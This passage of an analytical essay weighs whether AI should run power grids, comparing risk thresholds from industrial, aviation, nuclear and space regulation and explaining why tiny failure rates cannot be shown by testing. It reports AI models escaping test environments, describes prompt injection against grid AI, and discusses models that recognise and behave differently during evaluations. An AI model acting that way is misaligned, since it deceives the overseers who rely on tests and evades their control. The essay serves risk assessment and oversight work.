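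The first row looks less alarming to a single customer. If 100 million people share the savings equally, each gains $10 a year and accepts an extra 1% yearly chance of a week without power, which would cost them $1,000, and many people take worse gambles than this. A government that made thousands of small, unrelated choices by comparing expected losses with gains would benefit overall, because the gains on some would cover the losses on others. This is the best argument for using expected loss, and it explains why the method works well for decisions such as road repairs.

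A single grid can't average its losses over thousands of trials. Its customers have a 72% chance of 30 years of savings and a 28% chance of a disaster that costs more than three times those savings. The disaster is so dangerous because everyone loses power at once, including the neighbours and shops that would normally help somebody through a power cut. Society is often more averse to one large disaster than to many small accidents with the same total damage, and the rule leaves this out.

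The rule also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Suppose the grid company keeps the whole $1 billion a year but can lose at most its own value of $5 billion in a disaster. For the company, L is $5 billion and B/L is 20%, so it could profit from an AI that causes a disaster about once every five years. The public would bear the other $95 billion in losses. The company's calculation therefore can't replace one that a regulator makes on behalf of everyone who would lose power.

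Expected loss works better as a first test than as a final one. There is little reason to consider an AI further if it fails even with generous figures for B. But when an AI passes, the company and its regulator still have to decide whether they are willing to impose a 28% chance of disaster on people who may never have agreed to it.

### The cost of waiting

A company that turns down a good AI loses the AI's benefits every year. If the probability of failure were 0.05% with the AI and 0.1% without it, each year of delay would cost $1.05 billion, nearly all of it in ordinary savings. If the grid became so hard to run that the probability without the AI rose to 2%, each year of delay would cost $2.95 billion, most of it from preventable disasters.

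Some engineers expect the baseline to get worse in this way. In E&E News' *Wanted*, researchers at the French grid operator RTE and the US-based Electric Power Research Institute warn that grids with more renewable energy and electric vehicles will become too complex and fast-moving for human operators. Jeremy Renshaw, the institute's AI director, says that operators are "already stretched to the limit". According to Robb's figures, wind, solar, batteries and similar sources make up 12% of the capacity available for summer peaks today, and NERC expects that share to reach 34% by 2035.

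This is a good argument for giving operators more help, but a weaker one for replacing them. Yousu Chen, an engineer at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, told PNNL (2024) that operators want tools that explain the grid's current state, predict what comes next and recommend what to do, which are all forms of advice.

Speed is a stronger argument for letting AI act alone, since no operator could have approved a response in the last seconds before the Spanish grid collapsed. But automatic equipment with fixed rules was already acting that quickly, and some of it made things worse by disconnecting plants that the grid needed. AI would have helped only if it had made better decisions than that equipment did.

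Cyberattacks could leave operators just as little time. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) describes software that cuts off some customers to interrupt an attack before it does serious damage. The software scored 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are genuine, where 1 is perfect. If those two shares were equal, the software would miss 8% of attacks, and 8% of its alarms would be false. On a real grid, where attacks are much rarer than in a test, a larger share of the alarms would be false, and each false alarm could cut off customers unnecessarily. The developers also belong to a company working on the technology, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

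Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells equipment and security services to utilities, argues in POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an attack and recover from it. He points to recent incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from test environments and broke into several companies. He recommends faster software updates, separated networks and saved copies of known safe settings. Utilities could adopt all of these without giving an AI control of the grid.

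Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure have so far done less damage than the warnings suggest. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compares past blackouts and finds that those caused by cyberattacks were less severe and easier to repair than people feared. Johansmeyer considers it highly improbable that a cyberattack would cause a blackout affecting tens of millions of people. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the chance of a state carrying out a disruptive, AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure in a G20 country by July 2026 at 4%, and no such attack happened. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), a US energy official says the threat is growing as the grid expands, although the country has so far avoided a large-scale breach. This record is less reassuring if attackers' tools are improving quickly.

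Handing control to an AI could also make attacks easier. GovAI concludes that the main obstacle to a $100 billion attack is coordinating strikes on dozens or hundreds of targets. An AI that sends instructions to every power plant in a region might give an attacker one target instead of many. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that AI systems in the grid can attract attackers. It gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A company that adopts AI to defend itself has to include these new attacks in p_AI.

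### When it pays to wait for information

The break-even rule assumes that the company decides once, using what it knows today. This can go wrong when a step is hard to undo and better information is on its way. Keeping the choice open then has value, even for someone who cares only about average results, so the step should have to do better than break even. Arrow and Fisher explained this in 1974 in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

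Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI is as safe as the present team, with a 0.1% chance of failure each year, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw that raises the annual risk to 4.1%. The average risk is 0.9%, which is below the limit of 1.1%, so deployment is justified under the rule. A sound AI gains $1 billion a year. A flawed one brings the same benefit but adds $4 billion a year in expected losses, for an expected net loss of $3 billion. Now suppose that two years of testing, with the AI running alongside the team but controlling nothing, would reveal whether it has the flaw.

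| Choice | Average gain over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | $6 billion |
| Test for two years, then deploy only if the AI is sound | $22.4 billion |
| Deploy now, and withdraw the AI after two years if it is flawed | $22.8 billion |

Waiting gives up two years of benefits but is still worth far more than deploying permanently, because it would prevent a flawed AI from ever taking control. If the company could easily withdraw the AI, however, deploying at once would be slightly better than waiting. The case for delay therefore depends largely on how hard withdrawal would be.

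Replacing a flawed AI that runs a power grid could be very hard. Operators who leave take their experience with them, so the company would need to hire and train a new team while the AI was still running the grid. Van Soest and colleagues list dependence on a single supplier among the risks of AI in electricity systems. A company can reduce these problems by keeping its operators and maintaining its old software, but paying for both lowers the benefit of deployment, B.

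Refusing to deploy can also cause irreversible losses. People who die in a blackout that the AI would have prevented cannot benefit from a better decision later. An enemy may also act while an air-defence command delays. The Arrow–Fisher argument gives delay a value, but the company has to weigh that value against these losses, which will sometimes be larger.

Waiting also helps only if the company learns something from it. If the two years of tests could not distinguish a sound AI from a flawed one, the company would make the same choice with two fewer years of benefits, and would lose $400 million on average. Some problems might appear only once the AI is in control, or, as in the simulations by Tapia and colleagues, only once many companies use it. In that case, the company would learn more from a limited deployment that it can reverse than from waiting. RAND recommends that regulators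 set up protected test environments for grid AI before companies connect it to the real system. These would be most useful if they included the rare emergencies that might not occur in two years of ordinary operation.

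## How safe must a critical system be?

The break-even rule sets no upper limit on risk. If an AI saved enough money, the rule would allow a disaster every ten years. Regulators of chemical plants, aircraft and reactors usually decide how much risk is too much for anyone to bear before they consider what the benefits are worth.

### The risk to one person

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Great Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. HSE normally rules out an activity, whatever its benefits, if it exposes a worker to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000, or a member of the public to one above 1 in 10,000. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Risks in between are *tolerable*, meaning that people accept them in return for a benefit, provided that whoever creates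 them keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

HSE chose one in a million by comparing it with everyday risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any year is about 1 in 100, so an extra one in a million is hardly noticeable. People already accept about that much risk from electricity. The upper limits are cruder. HSE first proposed them for nuclear power stations, and they reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. The limit for the public is a tenth of the limit for workers.

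Few industries come near these limits. According to Risktec, a safety consultancy, a person would have to go hang-gliding 116 times in a year to run a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. About 1 in 21,000 British construction workers was killed at work in 1999/2000. An industry could be twenty times as deadly as construction and still be just within the limit, so most of the pressure to improve safety comes from the ALARP duty.

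Under that duty, a company has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a backup controller would cut the yearly chance of a week-long blackout from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the blackout would do $165 billion of damage, counting 5,000 deaths. The backup would then prevent about $15 million of expected losses a year. A company that only weighed costs against benefits would pay no more than that, but under ALARP it might have to pay several times as much. HSE doesn't set a multiple, though British nuclear regulators have used figures between about two and ten as a guide.

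A limit on individual risk works badly when one failure can affect everybody at once. The AI that just breaks even has a 1.1% chance of causing a disastrous blackout each year. If the blackout kills 5,000 of 100 million customers, each customer's yearly risk of dying this way is about 1 in 1.8 million, which is in HSE's broadly acceptable region. Yet over 30 years, the same AI has a 28% chance of causing a blackout that kills 5,000 people in a single week.

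### Accidents that kill many people

Safety engineers deal with this problem by drawing an FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill *N* people or more. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold increase. The regulator draws a straight line across the chart and treats the risk as intolerable if the curve rises above that line.

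HSE based its limit on a single political decision. Canvey Island, on the Thames, had a cluster of industrial installations close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger and, after the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE then proposed that an accident killing 50 people or more at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

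To extend that point to larger accidents, somebody has to choose the slope of the line. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills 100 times as many people has to be 100 times rarer:

50 deaths × 1/5,000 = 5,000 deaths × 1/500,000 = 0.01

So an accident killing 5,000 people would be tolerable if its chance were no more than 1 in 500,000 a year. This slope gives large accidents no extra weight, because accidents killing 10 to 100 people can contribute as many expected deaths as those killing 1,000 to 10,000. Dutch guidelines for industrial sites use a slope of −2, which requires an accident 100 times as deadly to be 10,000 times rarer. That would lower the limit for 5,000 deaths to 1 in 50 million a year.

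One argument for the steeper line is that a very large accident does damage that a death count leaves out. It can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town or destroy trust in the government. The argument against is that a steep line gives more weight to a death when many others die in the same accident, which could lead a regulator to prevent one death in a disaster instead of several in ordinary accidents. The case for some extra caution is fairly good for a power grid, since a region without power also loses much of its ability to rescue people.

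The break-even AI's 1.1% yearly chance of 5,000 deaths is 5,500 times the limit set by even the neutral line. But the present control room's 0.1% chance is also 500 times that limit. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam. A grid that keeps 100 million people alive through the winter is very different from a chemical plant beside a housing estate, and it serves far more people than the plant endangers. The comparison shows how demanding the industrial standard is, but it can't settle what a grid company should be allowed to do.

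Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. For transporting dangerous substances, a British body called a chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office called 1 in a billion unacceptable. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would therefore be acceptable under the British limit but not under the Swiss one.

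### From a tolerable accident to a tolerable machine

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, converts a limit on accidents into a limit on how often protective equipment may fail. The standard leaves the limit on accidents for each organisation's management to decide, as the 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) explains. Suppose a chemical vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the company will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. The protective system may then fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it.

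The standard sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before. For a system that works continuously, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 less than one per 100 million hours. These boundaries are round numbers chosen for convenience and are not based on accident statistics.

An AI that makes 900 balancing decisions an hour and fails harmfully in one per million would have a dangerous failure about every 1,100 hours, which is 90 times too often even for SIL 1. At one harmful failure per billion decisions, it would meet the numerical target for SIL 2. But keeping the risk of an accident that kills 5,000 people to 1 in 500,000 a year would require less than one dangerous failure per 4.4 billion hours. IEC 61508 does not let designers claim better than one per billion hours for any single system,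 so independent protection would have to provide the rest of the safety.

Meeting the target failure rate isn't enough to earn a safety integrity level (SIL). A system with few random faults can still have design faults, so the standard also prescribes how engineers should write and check the code. At SIL 2 and above, it advises against using AI to correct faults.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours does come from accident records. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that all system failures together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed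 that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to one kind of failure, such as losing all flight controls, and an aircraft can fail in many ways. The FAA adds that the figure is not its target accident rate.

John Rushby, a computer scientist quoted in Pike (2010), explains the number differently. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. For none of 100 possible catastrophic failures to happen in that time, each must occur less than about once per billion hours.

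Aircraft fleets are now much bigger, and a contributor to *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, argues that this makes the old limit perhaps 10 to 100 times too permissive. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft flying the same hours for 30 years would accumulate 450 million hours, and a failure with a probability exactly at the limit would have a 36% chance of happening in that time. The FAA has kept the limit because safety in service has remained acceptable. That is a reasonable defence for airliners, but it offers little support for applying the same limit to AI.

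In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risks of accidental death and fatal cancer that people living nearby already face. It later adopted a working target that a reactor's core should be damaged no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Core damage need not kill anyone if the containment building holds. The worldwide record is worse than the target. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged the cores of five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000.

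Grid planners in North America aim to have enough power stations that demand exceeds supply on no more than one day in ten years. This convention dates from about the 1940s and appears to be a rule of thumb, not a figure calculated from costs or deaths. It also covers only shortages of generating capacity, which operators can usually manage by cutting off groups of customers in turn. It therefore does not justify using an AI that collapses the grid once a decade.

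NASA allows a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew during a 210-day mission to the space station. According to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*, this includes the death or permanent disability of even one person. Launch and re-entry may each contribute 1 in 1,000, according to Spaceflight Now, which leaves about 1 in 590 for the months in orbit. A 2011 interview in Boing Boing attributes the overall figure mainly to debris and micrometeorites that could hit the spacecraft in orbit. NASA's estimate for the space shuttle when it retired was 1 in 90, three times the risk now allowed.

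| Standard | Limit as stated | What counts as a failure | Equivalent for a year of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | 1 in 1,000 per person per year | Death of that person | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE, public | 1 in 10,000 per person per year | Death of that person | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, large accidents | 1 in 5,000 per site per year | Accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 per hour | Dangerous failure of the safety system | 1 in 12 |
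| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million per hour | Dangerous failure of the safety system | 1 in 11,400 |
| Airliners | 1 in a billion per flight hour | One kind of catastrophic failure | 1 in 114,000 |
| US nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 |
| North American grid planning | 1 day in 10 years | Too little generating capacity | 1 in 10 |
| NASA, space station crews | 1 in 270 per 210-day mission | Death or permanent disability of a crew member | 1 in 155 |

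Severity explains part of this spread, since a few hours of rotating power cuts are much less serious than an airliner crash. But it can't explain why NASA accepts so much more risk for a handful of astronauts than aviation regulators accept for passengers. Astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it. SpaceNews reported that before the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon, its astronauts said they understood and accepted the risk, though they doubted that one number could express it.

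### "At least as safe as the people it replaces"

A grid company might prefer the simpler test of whether the AI is at least as safe as its present team. French railways have long applied a version of this rule, requiring a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The rule is appealing because nobody has to put a price on a life or choose the slope of a line. It also avoids waiting for perfection, which can lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, simulated the introduction of self-driving cars and found that allowing them when slightly safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

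But a change can be for the worse even if the average number of deaths stays the same. Suppose the present team causes a blackout every ten years that kills five people, and the AI would cause one every 10,000 years that kills 5,000. Both average half a death a year, so the AI passes. They would also rate equally on an FN-line with a slope of −1. Anyone who objects to the AI because they think a disaster that large does extra damage would need the steeper line, or some other way of counting that damage.

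As with the savings, the fair comparison is with a team that already uses the AI as an adviser. Even with that comparison, the test doesn't account for who gets hurt. An air-defence AI might stop more missiles than its human crew but also shoot down more friendly aircraft. Total deaths could fall, but pilots and airline passengers would face greater danger so that people on the ground could be safer. HSE's individual limits guard against the worst cases, because they cap the risk to each person regardless of how much others gain.

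Consent affects how much risk people will accept. Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, compared the death rates and benefits of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. His method assumes that people find the risks they live with acceptable, but they may not know about those risks or be able to avoid them.

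In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought many existing risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption. But they accepted higher risks from activities that were voluntary, familiar or under their own control. The group was small and unrepresentative, so the pattern is more useful than any particular rating.

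Grid customers never chose the present control-room team either, so a lack of consent doesn't by itself favour people over AI. But AI makes the danger unfamiliar and harder for anyone to control, which is one reason a government could reasonably require an AI to be several times safer than the team. Another is that the AI's failure probability is an estimate, while the team has a record covering decades. A wide margin protects the public if the estimate is too low.

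This makes "as safe as the people" a sensible minimum. HSE already expects new measures to improve or at least maintain safety standards, and the ALARP duty would still apply to an AI that met this minimum. If a $1 million safeguard could halve the risk of a major blackout, the company should buy it even if the AI was already safer than human operators.

### Attempts to set thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish two kinds of limit that AI developers could use. A *risk threshold* limits how likely a given harm may be. For example, releasing a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack costing a certain amount by more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the developer has to add safeguards, such as when a model can explain how to make a biological weapon.

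Risk thresholds are closer to what matters. They can put cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, and a company that sets its limit in advance cannot later decide that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the risk is hard to estimate, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the causes of AI failures are poorly understood. A strict threshold also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

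The right level for a risk limit depends on which risks it covers. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. An AI developer that divided its risks into 20 categories and applied the combined limit to each could accept 20 times as much risk without appearing to relax the limit.

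MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, compares AI with oil refining. The engineer writes that a well-run American refinery routinely accepts a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 a year that any one source of risk will kill one person. For a danger to everyone on Earth, the review cites Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, who decided he would leave if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% to 10% for human extinction caused by AI, which is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit.

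The engineer acknowledges that these figures are not directly comparable. The survey covers the whole field over an unspecified period, while industry estimates the yearly risk of one plant, and the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. Compton's colleagues could also use known physics to calculate what would happen, whereas the experts were giving opinions. The review's stronger point is that refinery managers estimate how much risk remains after all their precautions, while the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published such an estimate.

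Developers' frameworks still mostly describe capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage but sets no maximum probability for them. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to rely on published risk reports. In an earlier report of this kind, from October 2025, the company judged the risk of sabotage by one of its models to be very low but not completely negligible, and gave no number. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new policy also dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

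The law also fails to specify a frequency. California's 2025 act on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's criterion for large accidents starts at 50 deaths too, but it includes a frequency.

These frameworks mostly cover what a model could help somebody do, or might do if it escaped control. They were not written to limit how often it would mismanage a power grid, so a company that buys a model from a developer with a strict framework still knows very little about how likely the model is to fail when balancing the grid.

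### When nobody can measure the threshold

A regulator could fill this gap by adopting a limit from another industry, such as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. But a limit that nobody can check may do more harm than no limit, because the vendor would produce a calculation showing that its AI passed, and the company using it might then dismiss operators it would otherwise have kept.

Even an industry with long experience of estimating risk can miss software errors. According to the GAO, the US government's auditor, NASA's commercial crew programme determined in August 2019 that Boeing's spacecraft met the 1 in 270 requirement. That December, on an uncrewed test flight, a software error left the spacecraft's clock eleven hours wrong, and it never reached the space station. Engineers found and fixed another serious software error before it landed. One flight cannot disprove the 1 in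 270 figure, and a crew might have been able to correct the clock. But estimates of this kind account for debris strikes much better than for software mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Aviation regulators never rely on a calculated failure probability alone. The FAA will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can occur. It also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer believes that failure to be. Under a similar rule for power grids, an AI that could black out a region through one bad decision would be unacceptable, however low its claimed failure probability. The company would have to add an independent limit on what the AI could do, and an inspector could check that the limit was there without knowing how often the AI fails.

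## Can a very small failure probability be shown before deployment?

A vendor will usually support a safety claim with a trial in which nothing went badly wrong. How much such a trial proves depends on its length. If each decision has a chance *p* of a harmful failure, the chance that *n* of them all go well is, as before, (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became surprising, and they draw the line at a 5% chance:

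(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure probability after *n* decisions without a failure. It also works for hours or years of operation, as long as conditions stay the same and failures are independent.

| Claimed limit on failures | Faultless running needed to show it |
|---|---|
| One per million decisions, at 900 an hour | 139 days |
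| One per billion decisions, at 900 an hour | 380 years |
| One per 100,000 hours (the weakest level in IEC 61508) | 34 years |
| 1.1% a year (the AI that just breaks even) | 270 years |
| One per billion hours (the limit for airliners) | 342,000 years |

The 95% confidence level means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the trial, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the system meets the bound.

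A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the trial has to last more than 50% longer to show the same failure probability. Fixing the fault changes the software, and according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a claim only about the version tested. AI developers replace their large models so often that a trial of even a few years could outlast the model.

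This is a problem for the two-year trial considered earlier, which was supposed to distinguish a sound AI from one with a 4.1% yearly chance of disaster. Counting disasters could not do that, because the flawed AI would get through two years without one 92% of the time. If no disaster occurred, a company that initially saw a 20% chance of a flaw would still see a chance of about 19%. The trial would have to reveal the flaw in some other way, such as through near misses. That works if near misses and disasters come from the same mistakes, but a fault with one rare trigger may give no warning.

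### More copies, more debugging and faster tests

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the obvious solutions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce a single failure.

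Another approach is to debug the software and extrapolate from its improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

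Debugging a system until it has a very low failure rate takes so long because the bugs that cause the most failures show up first, leaving the rare ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. With a trained AI, the repair is often more training, which can change its behaviour in situations where nobody meant to change it.

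Tests can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls from 1.14 million years to 16 months. They thought this was little help for aircraft, whose flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second.

Growth in computing power has since weakened this part of their case. To show that it fails no more than once per billion hours, an AI that balances a grid would need to make 2.7 trillion decisions without a harmful error. If each decision took a tenth of a second to simulate, one computer would need about 8,600 years, but 10,000 computers would need ten months. A large language model may need several seconds per decision, which would make the test much more expensive, though perhaps still possible.

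Such a test would show only how rarely the AI fails in the simulator. Engineers build a simulator from what they know about the grid, and anything they left out would be missing from all 2.7 trillion decisions. If the real grid does something once in a thousand years that the simulator can't reproduce, running the simulator for longer won't show how the AI would respond.

Designers might instead combine several less reliable programs by majority vote. If three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in several billion hours. But testing cannot confirm that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli point out that if two of the programs actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and the engineers would believe their system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

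### Counting what engineers already know

Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion. They showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing, the observer should give it a 50% chance of running another *t* hours without failing. For that observer, a program that has just passed a 1,000-hour test is as likely as not to fail within the next 1,000 hours.

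To be confident of much more than this, the observer needs good reasons to trust the program before the test starts. The development method's past success is one such reason, but a weaker one than its users might expect. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program ten times out of ten, the next one still has a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of not being reliable enough.

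*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines earlier evidence with a trial without overstating either. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that few people can justify so much detail, and that the assumptions people make to supply it can determine the answer. They ask only for a statement the assessor can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". They then use the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits the statement.

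Call the prior confidence *θ*, the engineers' target *ε* and the limit they have to meet *p*. After *n* hours without failure, the lowest justified confidence that the system meets the limit is

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The formula assumes that a good system just meets its target and a bad one is just worse than the limit, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. The table shows how long a trial without failures must last to reach 95% confidence if the target is ten times stricter than the limit.

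| Confidence before the trial that the target is met | Limit of one failure per billion hours | Limit of one failure per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 373,000 years | 37 years |
| 80% | 198,000 years | 20 years |
| 90% | 95,000 years | 9 years |
| 94% | 24,000 years | 2 years |
| 95% | None | None |

If the limit is one failure per 100,000 hours, prior evidence can make the trial short enough to be practical. If the limit is one per billion hours, no feasible trial changes how confident anyone can be that the system meets it, so anyone who claims 95% confidence must already have had it before the trial.

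Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence in a self-driving car's safety partly on simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without using machine learning, because engineers know how to verify those. They would also consider the fraction of similar systems that proved safe after passing similar checks. No such population exists for a general-purpose agent running a grid, and a 90% starting confidence would be little more than a guess.

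Certification doesn't have to cover a system's whole life at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights in service. A regulator can first ask for enough confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then use those flights as evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet.

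A grid company has only one grid, but it could start with a small, reversible deployment, such as letting the AI adjust a few batteries. However, the evidence from that deployment may not hold when the AI runs the whole control desk, and customers bear the risk while the company gathers that evidence.

Engineers cannot show the very lowest failure probabilities, but measuring reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence science laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that ignoring the figure when they have it may mean missing a chance to reduce risk.

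### When the test differs from the job

The calculations so far assume that the trial resembles real use. Power grids change as companies close old plants and connect batteries and data centres, so a model can go out of date without anyone altering it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how far evidence from one setting carries over to another with fewer dangerous situations. In its example, a vehicle has completed 200 test scenarios in the new setting without failure, and the aim is to show that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84% to about 90%, but further evidence from the old setting adds almost nothing.

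Failure records can also be too coarse, showing when software failed but not how. A missile-warning system, for example, can miss a missile or report one that isn't there, and the two mistakes have very different consequences. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

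Sometimes nobody can tell whether the AI failed. Suppose it cuts off power to a town and the grid stays up. The AI may have prevented a blackout, or the grid might have been fine anyway. An assessor has to estimate what would have happened without the cut, usually with a simulation, so the measured failure rate is only as accurate as that estimate.

Random tests are also a poor guide to attacks, since attackers choose their inputs. Testers can look for weaknesses by acting as attackers, which is called red-teaming. Each weakness they find is useful, but finding none may only mean that real attackers will be more inventive than the testers.

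The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the US Department of Defense lacks standard, enforceable safety tests for AI, and recommends introducing them before the department buys a model. Such tests would help buyers reject bad systems, but a few thousand test questions couldn't distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in 10,000.

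An AI may also behave differently in a test because it can tell it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and made diesel cars run more cleanly during them. A large AI model may do this without anyone programming it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models of the time could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

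If an AI behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a million clean trials show only how it behaves when it is being tested. The safest kind of grid trial, in which the AI runs alongside the operators but controls nothing, is especially easy to recognise, because a capable agent could notice that its instructions have no effect on the grid. A narrow model that receives only temperatures and past demand has much less information for telling a trial from real operation.

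### Parnas and the missile shield

A realistic trial is sometimes impossible. In June 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not oppose weapons research in general. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the shield's software.

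Missile-defence software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but the enemy would choose what both looked like and could change them on the day of the attack. The enemy would also knock out some sensors and computers, and nobody could predict which. Only a nuclear attack would test the system realistically, and Parnas wrote that no large software system had ever gone into use without extensive testing under realistic conditions.

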